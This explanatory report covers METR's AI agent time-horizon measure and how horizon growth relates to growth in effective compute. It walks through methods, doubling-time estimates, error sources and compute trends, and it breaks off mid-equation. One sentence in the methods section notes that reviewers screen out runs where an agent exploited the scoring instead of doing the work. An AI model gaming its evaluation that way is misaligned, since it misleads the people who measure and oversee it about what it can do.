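# How much AI agent time horizon grows per tenfold increase in effective compute

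## Time horizon, effective compute and the ratio between them

An AI agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes with a success rate of about 50%. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

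Over the same years, developers put exponentially more computing power into training and found methods that used it more efficiently. Effective compute combines the two. Comparing its growth with the growth of the horizon suggests how much the horizon grows for each tenfold increase in effective compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) wanted such an estimate because compute may not keep growing at its past pace through 2030, and a forecast that simply extends the horizon trend can't account for a slowdown.

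### How METR measures a time horizon

The procedure starts with a collection of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues used 170. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules, takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom GPU code takes eight hours. The collection has since grown to about 230 tasks, according to a March note on METR's modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

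METR then needs a length for each task, and gets most of them by timing people it pays to do the work. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. David Rein, a co-author of the study, explained in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some people take many times longer than others, so the slowest would dominate an ordinary average. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no usable time.

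These people start each task without prior context, much as a new hire or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

Next, each agent attempts the same tasks several times. The original study used about eight runs per task, and the current procedure, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, a run must reach a certain level of human performance to pass. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

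The last step is to fit a curve. For each agent, METR models the probability of success on a task of length *t* as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

and finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the successes and failures. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Its average is roughly 0.6 in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With that slope, an agent whose horizon is two hours has a 65% chance on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task.

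The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. With a slope of 0.6, it is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes for the two-hour agent. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, but the two grew at almost exactly the same rate, so the choice between them made little difference to comparisons of growth rates over that period. "Time horizon" below means the 50% horizon unless another percentage appears.

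The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can run on its own, as is often assumed. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, even if an agent does them all. The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's reliability can vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, yet on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

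The horizon estimate for any single model is imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model of late 2025, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put more weight on the slope of the long-run trend than on the level of any one model. This makes sense because if every task is really half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves but the doubling time doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

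The protection no longer holds if the error in estimated task length differs between short and long tasks. Most of the longer tasks have not been timed with humans, and METR acknowledges in its January note that consistently misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR also warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### What effective compute adds to compute

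Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The total includes reinforcement learning where a source counts it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how the attempts score. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods and data have cut the training compute needed for a given capability since a reference date. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

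Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations. Two years later it trains another with 4 × 10^25, using methods that need a fifth as many operations for the same result. Training compute is 4 times higher and efficiency is 5 times higher, so effective compute is 20 times higher. The new model is about as good as one trained with the old methods on 2 × 10^26 operations.

The concept of effective compute is older than the time horizon metric. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. The number of operations grew by a factor of 300,000, and efficiency gains account for the remaining factor of 25.

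One can in principle count operations, but efficiency is harder to measure because it depends on what "the same result" means. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that any definition of effective compute has to choose a performance measure, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A new training method might reduce the compute needed threefold by that measure and tenfold when measured by success at writing software. Both figures for algorithmic efficiency would be correct, but they would give different estimates of how much effective compute has grown.

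Efficiency can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the saving as a function of compute, *f(C)*, where the new method needs *C/f(C)* operations to match the old one with *C*. In a made-up example, a method might halve the operations needed in a small training run, a twofold improvement, and cut them by nine-tenths in a large one, a tenfold improvement. A developer who adopted this method early and then only scaled up would seem to be making algorithmic progress the whole time. Multiplying compute by efficiency works best when the savings are about the same at every scale.

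Effective compute excludes inference compute, the compute a trained model uses while working on a task. Giving an agent more time to think or more attempts can therefore lengthen its time horizon without changing its effective compute.

### From two growth rates to a gain per tenfold

Horizon elasticity is the exponent *e* in the relation

$$H = k \cdot (A \cdot C)^{e}$$

where *H* is the time horizon, *C* training compute, *A* algorithmic efficiency and *k* a constant. A tenfold rise in effective compute, *A · C*, multiplies the horizon by 10^*e*. With an elasticity of 0.3 each tenfold doubles the horizon; with 0.5 it multiplies it by 3.2, and with 1 by ten.

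Whitfill and colleagues begin with something more general, in which the horizon is some smooth function of effective compute. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time, they get

$$\text{growth of } H = e \times (\text{growth of } C + \text{growth of } A)$$

with growth on a logarithmic scale. In the general case *e* is the local slope, and it may change as effective compute rises. It stays the same everywhere only if the function is a power law, as in the first equation. Rearranged, the second equation makes the elasticity equal to horizon growth divided by effective compute growth.

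Both rates must be in the same unit before one is divided by the other. Sources report them as doubling times, yearly factors or orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A quantity that doubles every *T* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) a year. The base-ten logarithm of that factor, 3.61/*T*, is the number of orders of magnitude per year.

| Doubling time | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
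|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 0.72 |
| 4 months | 8.0 | 0.90 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1.0 |

The seven-month row is close to the original METR trend. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. That is three times the yearly growth factor of a quantity that doubles every seven months, but a little under twice as many orders of magnitude per year.

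Efficiency gains convert to orders of magnitude in the same way. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that if better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, effective compute doubles every year without extra hardware. That is growth of 0.30 orders of magnitude a year. When growth is measured in orders of magnitude, the growth of effective compute is the growth of physical compute plus the growth of efficiency.

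In a hypothetical case, training compute grows fourfold a year (0.60 orders of magnitude) and efficiency twofold (0.30), so effective compute grows eightfold (0.90). If the horizon doubles every eight months, it grows by 0.45 orders of magnitude a year. The elasticity is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, and each tenfold rise in effective compute goes with a 3.2-fold rise in horizon. Doubling times give the same answer more directly, since effective compute doubles every four months and the horizon every eight, and 4/8 is 0.5.

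If the efficiency estimate was wrong and methods really improved fourfold a year, effective compute grew 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. The elasticity then falls to 0.375, and a tenfold rise in effective compute goes with only a 2.4-fold gain in horizon, even though the agents are no different. Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the three quantities to measure, and any error in it directly changes the estimated elasticity.

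In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues work backwards through the growth equation, using horizon growth, compute growth and a separately estimated elasticity to infer how fast algorithms improved. This is a reasonable way to estimate algorithmic progress, but anyone who put that estimate into the denominator and recalculated the elasticity would only get back the value that went in. Testing the elasticity requires an estimate of algorithmic efficiency that doesn't come from the horizon trend.

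### Size, constancy and cause

The ratio over a past period can be measured by dividing the growth rate of the time horizon by the growth rate of effective compute. If both rates are reliable, the result correctly describes that period, whatever caused the growth.

Two long-run averages give only one ratio, so testing whether the ratio is constant requires comparing different periods or models of different sizes. The unit of measurement already gives some reason to doubt that it is constant. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An elasticity estimated at short horizons could therefore be inaccurate at longer ones.

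Causation is the hardest of the three to establish, because any two quantities that grow exponentially have a steady ratio between their growth rates, even if neither affects the other. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6 times a year, or 0.20 orders of magnitude. Time horizon doubles about every seven months, and dividing its annual growth in orders of magnitude by 0.20 gives an elasticity of 2.5. Read causally, that would mean a company could multiply its agents' horizon by more than 300 by hiring ten times as many people. The arithmetic is equally valid for staff and compute, but compute also has a mechanism, and experiments could vary it while keeping training methods the same.

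Forecasting the effect of a compute slowdown requires a causal link between compute and horizon. Whitfill and colleagues derive one, but it depends heavily on their assumptions. In their main model, horizon depends only on the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments and not on researchers' labour, and developers devote constant shares of their compute to training and experiments. Under these assumptions, if compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast too, and horizon growth halves. If better algorithms instead came mainly from people, or from AI systems doing the research, efficiency could keep rising while compute stalled, and a forecast based on the same historical ratio would be wrong.

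## How fast the time horizon has grown

The seven-month figure comes from a straight line that Kwa and colleagues fitted to the logarithm of the horizon against release date for 12 frontier models from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or 6.8 months, which is 0.53 orders of magnitude a year. To see how much this depended on the particular tasks, they resampled the data 10,000 times, drawing task families, then tasks, then runs, and refitted the line each time. The 95% confidence interval is 166 to 240 days, or 0.66 to 0.46 orders of magnitude a year.

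That is much tighter than the interval on any one model's horizon, because models share most of the error. Tasks that take people the same time can differ a lot in how hard they are for an agent, and a sample that happens to contain hard ones lowers every model's horizon together, which lowers the trend line but leaves its slope about the same.

The same study already showed signs of faster growth. The doubling time for 2024 models alone was 143 days. OpenAI's o3, the last model in the series, was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Because there were so few recent models, Kwa and colleagues said only that the trend may have accelerated.

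### The faster estimates and their start dates

In August 2025, with more models to fit, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The 2024 figure is 42 days longer than the one from Kwa and colleagues, which shows that a single year's releases give only a rough estimate of the growth rate.

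In January 2026 METR moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. After METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February, *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter that follows METR's data, reported a doubling time of 123 days since 2023, with an interval of 100 to 149 days, and 183 days since 2019.

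These are the widely quoted "four-month" and "three-month" figures, which people often attach to the wrong years. Some commentary gives four months as the rate for 2024 and 2025 models and three months as the rate for 2025 alone, which puts both start dates a year too late. News reports have also said that the original 2025 chart showed a four-month doubling time, but its headline figure was seven months.

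In the latest estimate, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months across the older and newer task suites, which is almost exactly tenfold growth a year. The estimate comes from METR's November 20 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also reported the 3.6-month doubling time.

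| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days (166–240) | 0.53 |
| 2019 to February 2026 | 1.1 | 183 days | 0.60 |
| 2023 to late 2025 | Original | 165 days | 0.67 |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 1.1 | 131 days | 0.84 |
| 2023 to February 2026 | 1.1 | 123 days (100–149) | 0.89 |
| 2024 only | Original | 143 or 185 days | 0.77 or 0.59 |
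| 2024 to late 2025 | 1.1 | 89 days | 1.24 |
| January to August 2025 | Original | 135 days | 0.81 |
| Recent models, to November 2026 | 1.1 and newer | About 110 days | 1.0 |

Moving the start date from 2023 to 2024, with the same task suite and last model, cuts the doubling time by a third. Switching suites while keeping the dates fixed cuts it by a fifth. Growth in time horizon and growth in compute therefore have to be measured over the same years to be compared. Pairing a seven-month doubling time with compute growth since 2024, or a three-month doubling time with compute growth since 2019, would give an elasticity that doesn't correspond to any actual period.

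The three-month doubling time is probably too fast to rely on. It is based on two years of releases, and METR's November figure, which includes most of another year's models, is slower. About four months is a safer estimate for the recent period, and METR's current best estimate is 3.6 months.

It is harder to tell whether the growth rate jumped once or has been rising gradually. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trend shapes to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well and gave similar values for the past, but they diverged strongly after the last data point. Other measures provide some support for a speed-up. Epoch AI found one on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

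Models released after the old trend was fitted provide a better test of it. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, to allow for a faster recent rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours, a human work week. Starting from five hours in November 2025, doubling every seven months gives 16 hours after a year, and doubling every four months gives 40. The data are too imprecise to support such a close match with four months, since the last measurement used different tasks and an error of a factor of two is normal for a single horizon. Still, the result is evidence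 against the faster trend being only an artefact of a few models in 2024 and 2025.

### How well METR knows a single horizon

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how uncertain a single model's horizon can be. The first published estimate was 14.5 hours (870 minutes). In March, METR found that its fitting procedure had included an unnecessary penalty term, which made the success curves too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models by up to a quarter. Removing the penalty lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra reported a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

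The upper end of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes a person over 30 hours, so when an agent succeeds on many of the hardest ones, there is little data to show where its success rate falls to 50%. The estimate therefore depends on the fitted curve, and small changes elsewhere on the curve can move it a long way. According to METR's March note, if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine, even though its performance would have been strictly better. This is because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

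A few long tasks can change the measured horizon just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the difference came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. It succeeded every time on one task that its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores seemed legitimate.

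It therefore makes little sense to calculate a growth rate from two neighbouring models. In the 56 days between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 394 minutes to 870, and *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 49 days from that step. The newsletter took this as a sign of a breakthrough at Anthropic, but by its own calculation Opus 4.6 was only 1.4 standard deviations above the trend for all models, which is unremarkable.

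METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. METR had already explained in its February 2026 progress report that most of the tasks driving the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

The newer suite is meant to raise this ceiling. It contains more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon of a work week would have been outside the range of the older tasks. But longer tasks make it harder to measure how long people take, because paying several people to spend a week or more on each task is expensive. Relying more on estimated lengths makes the suite more vulnerable to errors in those estimates.

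### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

If the human times for all tasks are off by the same factor, the doubling time does not change. METR's success curve depends only on the ratio between the horizon and the task length, so every horizon is off by that factor too. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler tested how far this holds in practice. METR treats the average of the successful human times as exact. The reanalysis instead accounted for tasks with only a few attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that no one completed, whose length had to be estimated. It carried the resulting uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend, which widened the confidence intervals on horizons by 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, but the doubling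 time stayed within 10% of the original throughout.

Errors in recorded task times change the slope of the trend line only if they grow or shrink with task length. If recorded times are proportional to true times raised to a power *γ*, recorded horizons grow *γ* times as fast as true horizons on a logarithmic scale, and the measured doubling time is the true one divided by *γ*. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so only a large error would change the slope much. If the longest task times were overstated twofold relative to the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between, *γ* would be 1 + log 2 / log 10,000, or about 1.075. The true doubling time would then be 223 days instead of 207, still well inside the original interval.

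The same error distorts the doubling time much more over a short period, because it is spread over fewer doublings. The table shows the doubling time for four possible horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, calculated once from GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and once from o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025.

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-4 (34.8 months) | Doubling time since o3 (9.7 months) |
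|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (lower end of interval) | 5.5 months | 6.3 months |
| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 5.2 months | 4.9 months |
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 4.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 66 hours (upper end of interval) | 3.5 months | 1.9 months |

These two-point calculations exaggerate the uncertainty, because a real fit uses the models in between and part of the error in Opus 4.6's horizon would also affect the earlier models. The contrast between the columns still holds. Even the lowest value over three years gives faster growth than the old seven-month trend, but it is hard to tell that trend from one more than three times as fast using only ten months of data.

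Several errors that would tilt the trend are plausible, some making growth look too fast and others too slow. One comes from noise in the task lengths. METR's March note found that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimated lengths fall within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, which stretches the top of the scale and would make recent growth look faster than it was. The note's rough correction lowers the horizons of the newest models by around 30%, though anything from no change to 60% is possible, and makes no substantial difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5.

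Another possible error would make measured horizon growth slower than true growth. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

It is also uncertain how accurate the guesses are for tasks without a usable time. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 in this group. These are mostly longer tasks, so the missing times matter little for the growth from seconds to an hour but a great deal for the growth from two hours to twelve.

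SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, may show how errors in task lengths distort the measured growth rate. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. SWE-bench Verified's task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer who already knows the code would take. Kwa and colleagues suspected that these estimates fall especially far below the time an outside contractor would need when the bugs are easier. That would make the range of task lengths too wide and the horizon appear to grow too quickly.

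Even if task times were measured perfectly, the slope would depend on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than METR's human participants, who also fail more often on longer tasks. By that definition the doubling time is 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The difference in definition can produce a gap this large by itself. METR's horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%, while the alternative is the length at which the model's falling success curve crosses the human one. When the two curves have similar slopes, a shift in the model's curve moves that crossing point much further than it moves the 50% horizon. If the human curve were about 72% as steep as the model's on METR's logarithmic scale, the crossing point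 would move 3.6 times as fast, which matches the ratio of the reported doubling times. The human-relative definition is a reasonable one for estimating when models will match people, but a slope from one definition can't be combined with an elasticity from the other.

### Few tasks between one and four hours

Critics of the chart have objected that METR's suite has few tasks that take people between one and four hours. Most leading models of 2025 had horizons in this range, including o3 at 1 hour 50 minutes and GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. A few tasks could therefore have determined how fast the frontier seemed to move that year, and a developer that happened to train on similar problems could have raised its model's horizon a lot with a narrow improvement.

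The objection matters little for the long-run trend. The time horizon doubled almost 12 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and o3 (110 minutes), and less than one of those doublings was above an hour. The fit also uses an agent's results on every task, not just those near its horizon. Researchers who replace METR's logistic curve with other reasonable curves still find exponential growth.

The trend for 2025 alone is much more sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR acknowledged in its January note that the lack of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem, and the bootstrap intervals only cover the variation from drawing other tasks of the same kinds. Time Horizon 1.1 is a more direct check because it added tasks where the old suite had few. With the new suite, the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The doubling time since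 2023 changed by more, but it got shorter. If the speed-up had come from a few unrepresentative tasks, adding others should have weakened it.

### Growth outside benchmarks

All these rates measure progress on self-contained tasks, nearly all of which a program can score. Progress on other kinds of work may be slower. METR's November update included work that depends on judgment, and the models did worse on it. When the models designed new AI evaluations, for instance, METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reported.

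Developers' data on their own use of AI raise the same doubt about the growth rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons inferred from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated benchmark trend between June and October 2026.

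If that continues, a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by less in real research work than on METR's tasks. But four months is only about one doubling at the benchmark's pace, and the comparison is with inferred horizons, not METR's measurements of the same models. The mix of work can also change, unlike in a benchmark. Staff may hand over harder and vaguer jobs as the models improve, which would hold down the measured horizon even if the models got better at any given job.

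## How fast effective compute has grown

METR measures the time horizon with its own tests, but no comparable test exists for effective compute. Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use to train a model, so most training compute figures are estimates by outsiders. Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing older and newer models, often using those same estimates.

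### Training compute

One common way to estimate a training run's compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed they reach. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in two months at 30% of peak speed. For a closed model, any of these inputs may be a guess.

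In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier models was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, or 0.60 to 0.70 orders of magnitude. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000 times in total. The 90% confidence interval is a factor of 4 to 6 a year, or 0.60 to 0.78 orders of magnitude.

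Growth in training compute comes from more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that run length has increased about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, frontier training runs would reach that limit around 2027. If the number and quality of chips kept growing as before, training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

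### Claude models below 10^26 operations

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

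By comparison, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Some of the best models of 2026 therefore used less than a fifth as much compute as Grok 4. Epoch AI's trend follows the models with the most training compute, which don't always have the longest time horizons.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models started with about 3 × 10^26 operations, partly by working backwards from the cost of serving them. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov concluded in the same LessWrong thread that several of these models were probably below 10^26, and that the chips may have used a slower number format than assumed, which could explain the error. Nesov added that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

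Overestimates by outsiders would make the growth rate too high only if they had become larger over time, because overestimating every model by the same factor doesn't change the rate. Suppose the estimates for 2020 were accurate and those for 2026 are three times too high. Growth since 2020 would then be 0.62 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.70, or 4.2 times a year instead of 5. If the whole error built up over the last three years, growth during those years would be 0.54 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.5 times a year.

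Training compute may have grown even more slowly for the models that set time horizon records. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If Claude Opus 4.6 used at most 10^26, as Nesov's reading suggests, training compute rose at most fivefold in almost three years, or about 1.7 times a year (0.24 orders of magnitude). This comparison is crude because the models come from two developers, GPT-4 was one of the largest runs of its time while Opus 4.6 was not, and the GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate. But the horizon rose from about four minutes to about 12 hours between these two models, so an error in their compute figures matters for estimating how much the horizon grows per tenfold increase in compute.

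### Compute for training, research and customers

R&D compute includes training and experiments, and total compute also includes the inference used to serve customers. A growth rate for training, R&D or total compute doesn't necessarily apply to the other two.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute, excluding inference, from spending figures in its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how fully it used them. They report that this compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon between 2018 and 2025, which implies about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. If training took a constant share of R&D compute, as they assume, OpenAI's training compute also grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 0.70.

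Spending figures usually cover all of a company's compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's grew about 3x per year. Chip performance per dollar has also improved about 1.49x per year. If the companies' costs followed that trend, Anthropic's total compute grew about 6x per year and OpenAI's about 4.5x.

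| What grew | What it includes | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 (Epoch AI) | Training only | 5× (4–6×) | 0.70 (0.60–0.78) |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2018–2025 (Whitfill and colleagues) | Training and experiments | About 3.3× | About 0.5 |
| Anthropic's compute spending, since 2023 (Josh You) | All uses, in dollars | 4× | 0.60 |
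| OpenAI's compute spending (Josh You) | All uses, in dollars | 3× | 0.48 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 (Epoch AI) | All buyers and uses | 2.5× | 0.40 |

Anthropic's total compute has therefore grown very fast, but most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations. Much of the added compute must have gone to serving customers, running experiments or training its few largest models. Estimating training compute from the company's spending would give a much higher growth rate than estimating it from the models themselves.

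Training compute can grow faster than a developer's total compute for a while if training takes a larger share. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. It expected that leading developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by shifting more of their compute to training. If runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, the share of compute going to a single run would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year to sustain that pace. A share that started at 10% would reach 100% within five years.

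Developers can also increase their compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on chip production once that share is much larger. A training compute trend from 2020 to 2025 could therefore overstate later growth even if every estimate in it were accurate.

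Data on how companies divide their compute are still poor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) splits the compute of five large developers into research, training and inference, but with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish this split themselves.

### Efficiency from equal loss

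Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a better method shifts the whole curve of capability against training compute to the left, and that the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. For example, if models from 2021 needed 10^24 operations to reach some level of capability and models from 2023 needed 10^23, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or 3.2 times a year.

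The best-known estimate uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

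This approach relies on historical models, and compute and methods improved together over those years, so a regression can't easily separate their effects on loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 critique in which Whitfill argues that correcting for this kind of bias may reduce the total gain by about a factor of ten. The 2024 study's total was 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. A tenth of that would be 2,200 times, or 2.0 times a year.

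A loss-based estimate also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. This is a serious omission for time horizons, because that work includes the reinforcement learning that teaches models to use tools and work through long tasks. The estimate of threefold growth per year describes the years before 2024 reasonably well but could miss much of the progress since then.

### Efficiency from equal benchmark scores

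Comparing models by benchmark results captures progress after pretraining as well. The difficulty is that benchmarks don't last long. A test that GPT-2 could partly pass is useless for GPT-5, and one that challenges GPT-5 would give GPT-2 a score of zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

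$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(c - d)\big)$$

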